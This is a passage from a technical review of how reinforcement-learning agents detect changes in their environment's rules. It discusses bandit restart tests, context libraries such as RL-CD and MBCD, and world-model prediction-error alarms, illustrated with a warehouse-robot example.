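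In the DARLING paper of April 2026, Gerogiannis and colleagues challenged that claim too. For each possible starting time, MASTER in effect flips a biased coin to decide whether to schedule a short copy. A lemma in the proof counts how many of these starting times pass before a copy starts that could detect the change. The lemma considers only starting times before the next restart, but still gives each coin its original odds. Gerogiannis and colleagues object that restarts depend on which copies MASTER has scheduled, so considering only the times before a restart changes the odds. They believe the published regret bound is invalid unless someone finds a completely different proof.

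This may be too pessimistic. Whether MASTER has restarted before a given round depends only on the coins for earlier rounds, so there is no obvious reason it should affect that round's coin. Another condition in the lemma does involve the current round, so the proof may still need repair. Even if the proof has a gap, the claimed growth rate could still be true, but fixing the gap would not make the tests useful at ordinary horizons.

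### When the environment has many states

In a problem with many states, an agent can't sample an option until it reaches the right state. Gerogiannis and colleagues designed DARLING for this situation. It sets aside occasional episodes for probing, in which the agent picks every action at random and uses the results only to detect changes.

DARLING keeps a history of rewards for every combination of state, action and step within the episode. For each combination and each possible next state, it also keeps a history of ones and zeros that records whether the agent moved to that state. If the dynamics change, the average of at least one history changes too, and a GLR test can detect this. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 800 reward histories and 8,000 transition histories. When there are infinitely many states, DARLING can instead monitor a limited set of combinations if the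 rewards and dynamics are linear functions of known features.

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states, regret grows with √(SAH³NT), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, N the number of changes and T the number of episodes.

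As with DAL, the guarantee requires changes to be far apart. Random actions must also reach every state at every step with at least some minimum probability, which can be very small. If only one sequence of ten two-way choices leads to a state, a random agent reaches it on average once in 1,024 episodes and could easily miss a change there.

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten benchmarks, each lasting 50,000 episodes and averaging up to 659 changes. It earned more total reward than every rival on the benchmarks with abrupt changes, but it is less clear how much detecting changes contributed. In an environment with 1,000 combinations of state, action and step, their formula gives about one probing episode in 1,650, or about 30 in the whole experiment. Their threshold also requires a history of at least 14 observations to trigger an alarm, even for a switch from always 0 to always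 1. In the benchmark with the most changes, one came every 76 episodes on average, so DARLING can have detected few of them, and its underlying learner may explain much of its lead.

### Do all changes need detecting?

DAL and DARLING restart whenever they detect a change in any history. But if the right lever's payout rate drops from 10% to 5%, an agent that prefers the left lever has no reason to act differently. Suk and Kpotufe (2021) argue in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* that an agent needs to restart only when it has no safe arm left.

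An arm counts as unsafe if, over some stretch of n rounds since the last restart, always pulling it would have lost at least about √(Kn) compared with the best arm of each round, where K is the number of arms. An agent learning from scratch over the same stretch would lose roughly this much in the worst case, so an agent that stays with a safe arm loses little by not restarting. A "significant shift" happens once every arm has become unsafe.

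By this definition, even a change in which option is best may not matter. Suppose the agent is using the better of two levers when the other overtakes it by 0.1. The lever in use becomes unsafe only after about 200 rounds, so if the levers switch back after 100, the agent can ignore the change. If the difference were 0.5, the lever in use would become unsafe after about eight rounds.

Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, has a regret bound proportional to √((L̃ + 1)KT) log³ T, where L̃ is the number of significant shifts. META doesn't need to know L̃ in advance. If poor arms change 1,000 times but the best arm stays the same, L̃ is zero. However, even if the bound's unspecified constant were 1, the bound for two arms with no significant shifts would exceed T until about 70 million rounds, so at ordinary horizons it is no more useful than MASTER's bound.

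*Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) extends the definition to problems with infinitely many arms, where the agent will almost surely never sample an arm with the highest possible reward. In these problems, a change matters only if it leaves the agent without a good enough arm.

META must still try arms it has rejected, because otherwise it can't check whether its current arm is safe. It tries them during randomly timed "replays", which make all the arms available again. After 10,000 rounds without a restart, each round has a 1 in 800 chance of starting a 64-round replay, which is meant to detect differences of about 1/8 between arms. Longer replays start less often and are meant to detect smaller differences.

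Huang and colleagues argue for restarting after any change, because finding out whether the best arm has changed takes about as many samples as learning again from scratch. This is convincing when most changes affect the best arm. But if poor arms change often and the best arm rarely does, an agent that restarts every time keeps using samples to relearn which arm is best, although the answer is usually the same.

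## How can an agent tell new rules from rules it has met before?

DAL, DARLING and similar algorithms start learning from nothing after an alarm, which is wasteful if the old rules come back. Suppose cleaners polish the warehouse floor every week and the polish wears off after a few days. The robot alternates between a polished floor and an unpolished one, and it could avoid a lot of relearning by storing what it knows about each. Researchers call each set of fixed rules, such as those of the polished floor, a context.

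An agent usually stores a separate dynamics model and policy for each context it has met. It checks how well each model predicts the most recent transitions, then switches to the best one, or creates a new model if none predicts well.

Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, calculated how much an agent can gain by reusing old data. Their agent predicts noisy numbers whose average jumps S times among M values. Over T steps, its total error grows as √(ST) if it starts afresh after each change, and as √(MT) if it perfectly recognises every returning value. With 100 changes among four values, perfect recognition would cut the error to about a fifth.

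An experiment in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026) shows what an agent can lose without a library. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, practised balancing a pole under the simulated gravity of Mars, then Jupiter, then Earth, with a different pole each time. At the end of its Jupiter training, it could balance the Jupiter pole for 498 of 500 steps, but after training on Earth it could do so for only 22. An agent that stored separate policies for each context dropped only from 468 to 461. PPO did keep its skill on Mars, so learning new rules doesn't always erase old knowledge.

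### Two models of a corridor

Suppose the robot has stored two models of a corridor. In the normal model, "left" moves it one cell left and "right" moves it one cell right. In the swapped model, which it learned after a technician wired its motors the wrong way round, each command does the opposite. In both models, 10% of moves slip.

If a slip leaves the robot where it is, the first successful move shows which model is right, because the wrong model gives that move a probability of zero. This takes 1.1 moves on average. If a slip instead carries the robot one cell in the wrong direction, each move is nine times as probable under one model as under the other, so the robot needs several moves to rule out a slip.

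Suppose the robot has been using the normal model and runs a CUSUM detector for the swapped one. The detector keeps a count that rises by one with each move that fits the swapped model and falls by one with each move that fits the normal model, but never below zero.

| Count that triggers the alarm | Average moves to detect a swap | Average moves between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10 |
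| 2 | 2.3 | 110 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1,020 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 9,220 |

Moves into a wall may provide no evidence. If the robot drives "up" into the side wall of the corridor, both models predict that it will stay where it is, so repeating the move would not help it choose between them. But if the robot is at the left end wall and tries to go left, the normal model predicts that it will usually stay put, while the swapped model predicts that it will usually move right. This attempt is as informative as a move in the open.

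How long detection takes therefore depends on what the robot is doing. If it spends nine of every ten steps pressed against the side wall to load shelves, it needs about 48 steps to make the 4.8 informative moves.

### RL-CD

An early library of this kind was RL-CD, for "reinforcement learning with context detection", which da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006) introduced in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*. Each model is a table of estimated transition probabilities and average rewards. After every step, the agent updates its library as follows:

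1. It gives each model a transition score of 1 − Σ(o − p)². The sum covers all possible next states, p is the model's probability for a state, and o is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. The score runs from −1 to 1.
2. It gives each model a reward score, which is 1 minus a scaled squared error, and takes a weighted average of the two scores. The designer chooses the weights.
3. It multiplies the result by a confidence of (N/M)², where N is the number of times the model has learned from this action in this state, up to a maximum of M.
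4. It moves the model's running quality a fixed fraction ρ of the way towards this number.
5. It switches to the model with the highest quality. If even that quality is below a threshold, it creates a blank model and switches to it.
6. It updates only the model now in use with the new observation.

The confidence weight stops the agent from judging a model on actions the agent has hardly tried. If M is 20 and the model has 10 examples of an action, its score for that action counts for only a quarter as much as it would with 20. A blank model's confidence is zero, so its quality also starts at zero. The threshold must therefore be negative, or the agent would keep creating new models.

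In the corridor, a move that fits a model scores 0.98, and a move that contradicts it scores −0.62. If ρ is 0.1, confidence is full and only transitions count, the swapped model overtakes the normal one after six moves without a slip. If the robot had no swapped model and the threshold were −0.1, it would create a new model after about ten moves. Until then, it would update its normal model with data from the swapped corridor.

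Randomness makes the threshold harder to set. A correct model's average transition score is the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 0.82 in the corridor but only 0.1 where an action is equally likely to lead to any of ten cells. If a change sent the robot to ten different cells, the old model would score −0.1 on every move. Its quality would never fall below a threshold of −0.1, so the robot would not create a new model.

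### MBCD

RL-CD's tables require a limited number of states, but a robot with many continuous sensor readings almost never meets exactly the same state twice. In *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021) replaced the tables with neural networks. Their algorithm, MBCD, gives each context an ensemble of five networks. Each network predicts an average and a spread for the reward and for every number in the next state. Where data are scarce, the networks tend to disagree, which widens the spread of the combined prediction.

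MBCD keeps a CUSUM statistic for each stored context k:

Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ + ln[pₖ(outcome)/p_current(outcome)]).

When at least one statistic passes the threshold h, MBCD switches to the context with the highest statistic. It uses a multivariate version of CUSUM because each outcome consists of many numbers.

An unknown context has no model to supply a probability. MBCD instead uses the probability density the outcome would have if a model with the current model's spread had missed it by δ standard deviations in every number. With d predicted numbers, each step then changes the statistic for a new context by

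(d/2) × (average squared error of the current model − δ²),

where errors are in standard deviations. For the simulated robot in their main experiment, d is 18, δ is 2 and h is 100. If errors jump to 3 standard deviations, each step adds 45 and MBCD creates a new context on the third step. If they rise only to 1.9, the statistic tends to stay at zero however long the change lasts.

Alegre and colleagues take their guarantees on false alarms and detection delay from the classical theory of CUSUM. Under that theory, a threshold of 100 gives at most about one false alarm in 10⁴³ steps.

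The theory assumes that the agent knows the models exactly, but MBCD has to learn them, so in each new context it starts testing for changes only after a warm-up period, which ends when its networks' predictions largely agree. The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover alarms for new contexts, because the stand-in for the new model assigns the same density to every possible outcome. The stand-in therefore isn't a probability distribution, and the ratio isn't a true likelihood ratio.

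The experiment used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. It faced normal conditions, a faulty joint, a headwind and a new target speed. MBCD responded within a few steps of a change, and its performance became nearly optimal once earlier contexts began returning, at around step 160,000. Two learners that used a single policy for all contexts did worse. In a harder test after initial training, the context changed every 25 steps, and MBCD still earned almost as much reward as an oracle that always knew the context.

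MBCD never created a separate model for the wind. It used its model of normal conditions instead and lost little reward in the long run. Merging the two contexts was reasonable in that experiment because the same policy worked in both.

### When the agent knows the possible rules

Sometimes an agent already has accurate models of the rules before and after a change, as the robot does in the corridor. It then only needs to work out which model applies, and it can choose its actions partly to find out. It could treat which model applies as a hidden part of the state and solve the larger planning problem, but this usually takes too much computation.

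Banerjee, Liu and How (2016) proposed a cheaper method in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*. Detection is faster when each step provides more evidence, and the agent's policy affects how much evidence it gets. If T₀ and T₁ are the transition probabilities before and after the change, action a in state s provides average evidence of

Σ T₁(s, a, s′) ln[T₁(s, a, s′)/T₀(s, a, s′)]

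after the change, where the sum covers all next states s′. In the corridor, this is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76 nats, for "left" and "right", and zero for "up".

The most informative action may not be the most rewarding one, so Banerjee and colleagues set two thresholds on the evidence for a change. Below the lower threshold, the agent follows the best policy for the old rules. Between the two, it chooses the most informative action in each state. Above the upper threshold, it switches to the best policy for the new rules. The robot would keep loading shelves until it had some evidence of a change, then take a few steps left or right to check.

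If the rewarding policy produces no evidence, whether the robot ever checks for a change depends on the detector. CUSUM would stay at zero while the robot was pressed against the side wall, so the robot would never check. Shiryaev's Bayesian statistic rises even without evidence, because a change is more likely to have happened as more time passes. With a hazard rate of 0.01, the odds of a change reach about 1.7 to 1 after 100 uninformative steps. The robot would therefore eventually check, much as Mellor and Shapiro's bandit algorithm returns to a neglected lever.

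Banerjee and colleagues tested their method on a shop that decides how much stock to order, where the pattern of customer demand changes at an unknown time. The shop observes only what is left on its shelves. If it sells out, it can't tell whether customers wanted 6 units or 16, so ordering extra stock reveals more about demand.

When there was room for 20 units and each lost sale carried a penalty of 100, an oracle that knew the time of the change had a cost of 4,057. An agent that followed the old policy until an alarm went off had a cost of 4,980, and one that used the two-threshold method had a cost of 4,579. Across six settings, the two-threshold method removed 29% to 43% of the extra cost of not knowing when the change happened. The researchers tuned the thresholds to minimise cost in each setting, so an agent that had to choose them in advance might gain less.

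The best alarm threshold can also depend on the agent's current state. Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022), in *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, proved this for an agent that switches once between two known policies. They minimised an approximation of regret that is accurate only if the agent's starting state soon stops mattering. The best threshold probably varies because waiting one more step is worthwhile if the next observation will be informative, but not if the agent is about to drive into a side wall.

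### Libraries full of near-duplicates

Later systems follow the same basic rule. In *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026), for example, a bandit agent scores its stored contexts on recent data after an alarm. It reloads the best one if its score is high enough and otherwise creates a new one.

Vicco Zarate and Vicco tried to make false alarms less harmful. Their agent gives each context a simple linear model. After an alarm, it collects more transitions and checks whether the current model still explains them. If so, it adds the new data to that model. Otherwise, it looks for a match in the library. It creates a new context only if a model fitted to the recent data predicts that data much better than any stored model does.

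This worked well for pole balancing. In 26 of 30 runs, the detector met the researchers' target of detecting both changes within five episodes, raising no false alarms and giving each of the three environments its own context. On Half-Cheetah, it missed this target in all 30 runs. On average, each run produced 24.5 false alarms and 21.8 contexts for three environments, although the alarm threshold was nominally set for one false alarm in 100 million steps.

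The likely causes are that a linear model fits a running robot's motion poorly and that the model's errors change when the robot moves differently. Even when the robot used the same gait throughout, the detector created too many contexts (6.5 on average), and in 14 of the 30 runs it also merged two environments into one.

The researchers solved this by making the robot perform the same 64 movements at the end of every episode, whatever policy it was using, so any differences in its response had to come from the environment or from chance. This method met the target in 29 of 30 runs and detected each change after one episode. The test movements took up about 6% of the robot's steps, and the robot had to return to a standard starting position each time, which may be impossible outside a simulation or test rig.

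Dick, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, handled the influence of the agent's behaviour differently. Their algorithm, SWOKS, compares batches of recent experience with older ones. After an alarm, it tries each stored policy in turn and checks whether the new data resemble the data that policy produced before. Dick and colleagues argue that trying policies is sometimes the only option. If tasks differ only in which of four corners holds the reward, the agent has to visit the corners to find it.

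### Thresholds and merged contexts

An agent that creates new contexts less readily will merge more contexts that it should keep separate. When Dick and colleagues ran MBCD on Half-Cheetah without the simulated experience it normally uses for training, it gave similar tasks the same label and earned less reward than SWOKS. But SWOKS can make the same mistake. One of its settings controls how different new data must look before it flags a change. With this set to 1.4 instead of the standard 1.1, SWOKS treated four different tasks as one.

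Designers usually adjust such settings for each task. Alegre and colleagues used a threshold of 100 for Half-Cheetah and 1,000 for a simple maze, and changed δ from 2 to 2.5. Vicco Zarate and Vicco chose their 64 movements after comparing seven kinds of movement and five ways of analysing the response, using the same three environments where they later tested the detector. Most combinations never met the target. An agent facing unknown rules wouldn't have examples of them for tuning.

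An agent can reduce the harm from a wrong match by not relying entirely on the context it thinks it has recognised. In the pole-balancing task, Vicco Zarate and Vicco compared two ways of choosing a stored policy. One always used the top-ranked policy for the recognised context and succeeded in 59% of test episodes. The other kept a probability for each context and learned from how well each policy was currently doing, and it succeeded in 83%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the probabilities and how much from the feedback.

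### Mixed contexts and slow drift

Late alarms can also leave mislabeled data in the library, because the agent stores data from the new context under the old one until it detects the change. Suppose the robot has stored 100 trips under "dry floor", but 10 of them were on the polished floor. If delays average 0 on the dry floor and 1 on the polished floor, its estimate for the dry floor will be 0.1 too high on average, and reusing the record won't correct the error.

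Gafni and colleagues show that such errors can accumulate until they outweigh the benefit of reusing data. Their algorithm therefore limits how much each block of stored data can influence later predictions. It achieves nearly the full benefit of perfect recognition if there are at most about √T changes in T steps, for example 100 changes in 10,000 steps. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can achieve this when changes are more frequent.

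A new context may also combine parts of old ones. If ten features of the warehouse can each change independently between two conditions, there are 1,024 possible contexts, and an agent that stores a complete model of each context could need 1,024 models. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) studies an agent that instead reuses past data selectively, because only some transitions and rewards change between deployments. The agent is told when each deployment begins, but not which transitions and rewards have changed.

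An agent can also mistake a new layout for new rules. *Before We Adapt* (2026) distinguishes the rules that govern how an environment responds from details such as its geometry. If someone moves the warehouse shelves, "forward" still moves the robot one cell unless something blocks it. But a table of transitions between particular cells would be wrong wherever a shelf had moved, so RL-CD might create a new model even though the rules are the same.

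A library of models also handles slow drift poorly. As its wheels wear down, the robot can keep updating its current model, but that model will no longer describe the robot with new wheels. If it instead creates a new model whenever errors grow too large, it will collect a series of similar models for one gradual change.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the list of contexts with numbers that a neural network calculates from recent transitions. These numbers can change gradually, and a second network forecasts them ten updates ahead. The agent therefore doesn't have to decide when one context ends and another begins. However, the networks learn from contexts the agent has already met, so their output may be unreliable when the rules are entirely new.

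## Can a learned world model's prediction error serve as an alarm?

An agent with a neural world model already calculates prediction errors to train the model. If these errors jump after training, the environment may have changed. The agent could then detect changes with almost no extra computation, using one model instead of a library of models.

### The surprise a world model already computes

Many of the agents in this research use Dreamer, a family of algorithms that learn a world model and train a policy mostly on imagined experience. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3. The world model compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state. At every step it does the following:

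1. It updates a summary of the past, using the latest latent state and action.
2. From this summary alone, it predicts how probable each new latent state is.
3. It receives the new image and makes a corrected estimate from the image and the summary together.
4. It calculates the KL divergence of the corrected estimate from the prediction.

Training reduces this divergence, so the model learns to predict the latent state it would infer after seeing the image. It also learns to reconstruct the image from the latent state, because otherwise it could make its predictions perfect by storing no information in that state. DreamerV3's training loss counts any divergence below 1 nat as 1 nat, so a detector should use the divergence rather than the loss.

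Suppose the warehouse robot's latent state is its cell, and its camera always shows which cell it is in. When "forward" works, the model's probability for the new cell rises from 95% to 100%, a divergence of 0.05 nats. When the wheels slip, the probability for the old cell rises from 5% to 100%, a divergence of 3 nats. This divergence measures the change in the robot's belief about where it is, not about its slip rate, and here it equals the Shannon surprise. Ordinary slips therefore still produce high surprise, and the agent needs some way to decide how much is too much.

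### An alarm without a hand-set threshold

Zollicoffer and colleagues used this divergence to build a detector for DreamerV2, the previous version. They wanted to catch sudden, permanent changes that nobody had anticipated. These could be visual, such as cars in a video game turning black, or functional, such as a door that no longer opened with its key. Setting a threshold by hand requires guessing how large such changes will be, so they derived the threshold from the model.

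The model estimates the latent state in four ways: from the history and the image together (F), from the history alone (H), from the image alone (I), and from neither (N). The detector raises an alarm if

D(F‖H) > D(F‖N) − D(F‖I).

The left side is the usual surprise. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to its full estimate with the image alone than with no information.

In a well-trained model, the left side should be small because training minimises it. The right side should be positive because an image normally reveals a lot about the situation. After a change, the history leads to wrong predictions, which raises the left side. The model may also misread the unfamiliar image, which lowers the right side. If the right side becomes negative, an alarm is certain, because the left side is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

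Zollicoffer and colleagues show that a model stays within the bound if its predictions exactly match its corrected estimates, it describes the training environment correctly, and the image is informative. No model of a partly random world can meet the first condition. Even with a perfect model, the divergence averages 0.2 nats over the robot's moves. They also note that KL divergences don't behave like ordinary distances, so a model could break the bound when nothing has changed. They offer the bound as a useful approximation for detection, not a strict guarantee.

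Suppose the warehouse has 100 cells. With no information, the model gives each cell a probability of 1%, and from the image alone it gives the right cell 90%. The right side of the bound is then ln 90, or 4.5 nats. A slip scores only 3 nats, so it doesn't set off the alarm. The alarm goes off only if the history gave the robot's actual cell a probability below about 1.1%, which is hardly better than a blind guess. If someone swaps the robot's motor wires, the first move in the wrong direction will set it off.

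But suppose someone polishes the floor and "forward" starts to fail half the time. Each failure still scores 3 nats, so the alarm never goes off, although ten slips in 20 moves would be almost impossible on the old floor. The bound tests each step separately and, unlike CUSUM, doesn't add up evidence across steps.

### How the bound performed

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world with a key and a locked door, in four Atari games, and in four image-based control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated body walk. They then changed each environment and let the agent keep acting without further learning.

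Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the bound with two other detectors. RIQN, from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), predicts the distribution of each feature of the observation from earlier values and runs CUSUM on the errors. PP-MARE, which they created for the comparison, produces one image from the predicted latent state and one from the corrected state, and raises an alarm if the average pixel difference between them exceeds a threshold. They tuned both detectors' settings for each environment.

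| Result | KL bound | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, grid world | 1% or less | 3% | 52% |
| False positives, Atari average | 1% or less | 1% or less | 31% |
| False positives, control average | 1% or less | 1% or less | 27.5% |
| Delay, movement commands reversed (grid world) | 0.01 or less | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Delay, cars turn invisible (Freeway) | 0.01 or less | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Delay, one arm stops working (Boxing) | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
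| Delay, gravity grows stronger (Seaquest) | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 |
| Delay, large increase in damping (pole) | 25.0 | 94.5 | 1.7 |
| Delay, large increase in friction (walker) | 5.9 | 2.0 | 13.6 |

Delays are average numbers of steps. The bound's clearest success is its low false-positive rate, and it also ran hundreds of times faster than RIQN. But if the rates are per step, even a 1% rate means an average of one false alarm every 100 steps. Because the bound has no adjustable setting, a designer can't accept slower detection to get fewer false alarms.

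The results for detection delay are less one-sided. In the 24 control tests, the bound was the fastest in seven and tied for fastest in another, while PP-MARE and RIQN were the fastest in eight each. Eight of the tests changed only friction or damping, which affects how things move but not how they look. The bound was the fastest in none of these, yet in seven of them its surprise score separated changed from normal steps better than either rival's score did. This would be expected if the evidence was spread over many steps, each too weak to break the bound. On a four-legged robot with stiffer joints, no method did much better than guessing.

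Some of the very short delays are also hard to interpret. In half of the control tests, the change was present from the first step of the episode. Surprise tends to be high in the first few steps even in an unchanged environment, because the model has almost no history to predict from.

RIQN may have been a weak baseline too. Haider and colleagues created new tests of altered dynamics and PEDM, a detector that uses an ensemble of networks to predict the next state. According to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), RIQN did much worse than PEDM on those tests. PEDM was also the strongest detector of altered dynamics in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which used a simulated lunar lander, although it involved a trade-off with speed. Zollicoffer and colleagues didn't compare their bound with PEDM.

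The bound can work with other world models if they have a suitable latent state. With a transformer-based model, the delays in Freeway rose to between 3 and 13 steps. A diffusion model that generates images directly has no such state, so the researchers used PP-MARE with it instead.

### Prediction errors on robots

Instead of comparing latent states, Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, compared predictions with sensor readings. At each step, a trained DreamerV3 agent imagines its next 16 steps, including its own actions. Once those steps have passed, it calculates the average error

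(1/16) × Σ |predicted value − measured value|,

where the sum covers the 16 steps. It does the same for rewards. These averages are called residuals.

In simulation, a two-legged walker fell to its knees when gravity rose by 50%, and both residuals increased. A robot arm was holding a ball in place when the researchers tripled the gear ratio of its elbow. The arm's observation residual rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But the residual had peaked at about 1.5 earlier, while the arm was fetching the ball under normal conditions. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have caused a false alarm during the fetch.

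The researchers also hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick as it flew around a square. The residual jumped, then returned to its usual level once the quadcopter regained its balance. This shows that the signal works outside simulation, but the blow was brief and did not change the rules of flight.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes an agent that uses its world model's prediction errors as an alarm. The agent predicts 15 steps ahead and keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation for each of two prediction errors. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its mean, the agent resumes training its world model and policy, using only data from after the alarm. It stops training when the prediction errors, the reward and several internal training measures have settled.

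The researchers tested this on three machines:

- *A simulated walker.* They halved the gear ratio of one randomly chosen joint. Over ten runs, the walker was back on its feet within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, though it still tripped occasionally.
- *ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in the Isaac Lab simulator.* They cut the speed of three motors in one hind leg to a third. In nine runs, its gait became stable again after about 5,000 steps on average. In another run the training measures never settled, and the attempt ended in failure.
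- *A real car at one-tenth scale.* They trained it in simulation and then moved it to a real track, where the observation residual surged and the car crashed. Its driving became stable after about eight minutes, and its reward reached the simulated level after roughly half an hour.

The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the observation residual barely changed. The error in one variable, the car's turning speed, had risen sharply, but averaging it with the errors in the other variables hid the rise. Domberg and Schildbach had seen this in their earlier experiments, and suggested monitoring individual variables or small groups of them. This would reveal local faults, but each additional variable monitored adds another chance of a false alarm.

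Neither study reports a false-alarm rate or a distribution of delays. In the earlier example, a threshold of three standard deviations gave the robot a false alarm every 740 trips. At the car's 20 steps a second, the same rate would mean a false alarm every 37 seconds. But the car's successive predictions overlap, so its residuals aren't independent and the actual rate could be quite different. The experiments show that the system can recover after real faults, but not how often it would start relearning when there is no fault.

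### Long predictions

Small errors build up when a model uses one prediction as the starting point for the next. Even with a perfect model, the warehouse robot's position after one "forward" move typically differs from the average prediction by 0.2 cells. After 16 moves, the typical difference is 0.9 cells because the number of slips varies.

Long predictions can nevertheless make a lasting change easier to detect. On the polished floor, where half the moves fail, the average prediction would be wrong by 0.45 cells after one move and by 7.2 after 16. The effect of the change grows faster than the random variation, which is also why adding up evidence works in CUSUM. But the effect of flaws in the model grows just as fast. If the model underestimates the normal slip rate by two percentage points, its prediction will be off by 0.3 cells after 16 moves on an unchanged floor.

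*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) measured how prediction errors accumulated over 100 steps, or five seconds, on a real crane. All the learned models were more accurate than a physics simulator at short range, but this advantage generally did not last the full 100 steps. The paper's detector uses predictions 20 steps ahead. Domberg and Schildbach chose a similar prediction length to balance accuracy against computation, but did not test how well other lengths worked for detection. The bound of Zollicoffer and colleagues uses predictions only one step ahead, which avoids accumulating error but loses the benefit of predicting further ahead.

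### Rarely visited states

A world model learns from the states its agent visits, and a good policy avoids most states. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested how this affects detection in the grid world. They disabled the goal and checked whether the detector flagged only the agent's attempts to use it. Its accuracy was 49%, partly because it also flagged views of the door that the agent had rarely seen in training. When they trained another agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 91%.

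Whether an alarm set off by a rare state is false depends on the alarm's purpose. Domberg and Schildbach point out that the policy and the world model learn from the same data, so a large error suggests that the policy's training didn't cover the situation well either. That may justify an emergency stop, even if the rules haven't changed. They didn't separately test rare states under unchanged rules.

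### Changes that the model hides

A model that adjusts its predictions to new conditions may show little error after a change. Beddow and colleagues tested this with a world model that receives an estimate of the crane's hidden properties, such as motor strength. A second network infers these properties from recent movements. The world model had trained in simulation with motors of many strengths, so it could predict a weak motor's behaviour well once the estimate had adjusted.

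The experiment included 240 runs, 80 normal and 160 with a weakened motor or a blow to the load or cable. The model's prediction error scored 0.81 in average precision when the model used the latest estimate, and 0.90 when the estimate stayed fixed at its normal value. Guessing scored 0.17, and a perfect detector would score 1. The agent can therefore adapt its predictions for control while using a second, unadapted prediction to check for changes.

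They also used the estimate itself as a second alarm. This helped especially when the only data came from cameras, which added a lot of noise. In that setting, their transformer model scored 0.46 with prediction error alone, 0.69 with the estimate alone, and 0.77 with both. The estimate was better than prediction error at detecting moderate motor faults but worse at detecting sudden blows.

A fault can even reduce the prediction error. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) studied robots whose motors distort their commands, for example by turning every movement slightly or making it too short. When a robot moves less than it should, there is less movement to predict, so the errors may be smaller than for a healthy robot. For weak distortions, the size of the error was close to useless for detecting the fault. Its detection scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.60, where guessing gives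 0.5.

Li and colleagues instead looked at the direction of the error. They used the model to work out how its prediction would change under each of several possible distortions, and measured only the part of the error that matched those changes. This improved detection by up to 0.38 on the same scale. On a real robot arm, the method detected a 10-degree offset in the base joint that the joint's own sensors didn't register, and correcting for it reduced the typical reaching error from about 37 mm to between 3 and 5.5 mm. The method requires a list of possible distortions in advance, much as CUSUM requires the distribution after the change.

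A video model's prediction error may depend more on how an object moves than on whether the movement is physically possible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, showed a model a simulated ball that either stopped or kept falling, above a solid platform or a gap. Stopping produced the larger average error in both cases, although it is impossible only above the gap. A threshold chosen on other scenes wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events. A large error can therefore mean that an ordinary event is hard to predict. This model watched videos without acting in them, so an agent's model might not fail in the same way.

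### Models that keep learning

If an agent continues to train its world model after a change, the model learns the new rules and the error falls again, so an agent that misses the first few hundred steps of high error may never detect the change. In the 2026 robot experiments, the residuals fell as the agents relearned, and ANYmal's internal prediction loss became lower than it was before its leg was damaged. But those agents had stopped learning before the change and resumed only after the alarm, so the experiments didn't test whether continuous learning would have hidden the change. Zollicoffer and colleagues also kept their models fixed.

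Continuous learning also makes it harder to define a normal error. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) found one-step latent surprise too weak and noisy to trigger an alarm reliably. Yang instead ran CUSUM on the training loss, measuring it against a rolling baseline because the loss drifts as the agent learns.

A rolling baseline can miss slow changes. If the small car's tyres wear down a little on every lap, the average residual used for comparison rises along with the current one, and no single step stands out. Comparing the residual with a fixed record from when the tyres were new would reveal the wear. But Beddow and colleagues, who use a fixed record, warn that it can cause false alarms when a machine moves to new but normal conditions, such as different terrain.

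## Does an unfamiliar observation show that the environment has changed?

A world model's prediction error depends on what the agent observed before, what it did and what followed. Many detectors check only whether the latest observation is out-of-distribution, or unlike the agent's training data. Such a detector can show that a robot is in an unfamiliar kind of room, but not whether the robot's actions still have the same effects.

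### Measures of unfamiliarity

*OOD-RL-Bench* includes a detector of each common type. One measures distance. It calculates the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training observations, and gives a new observation x the score

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

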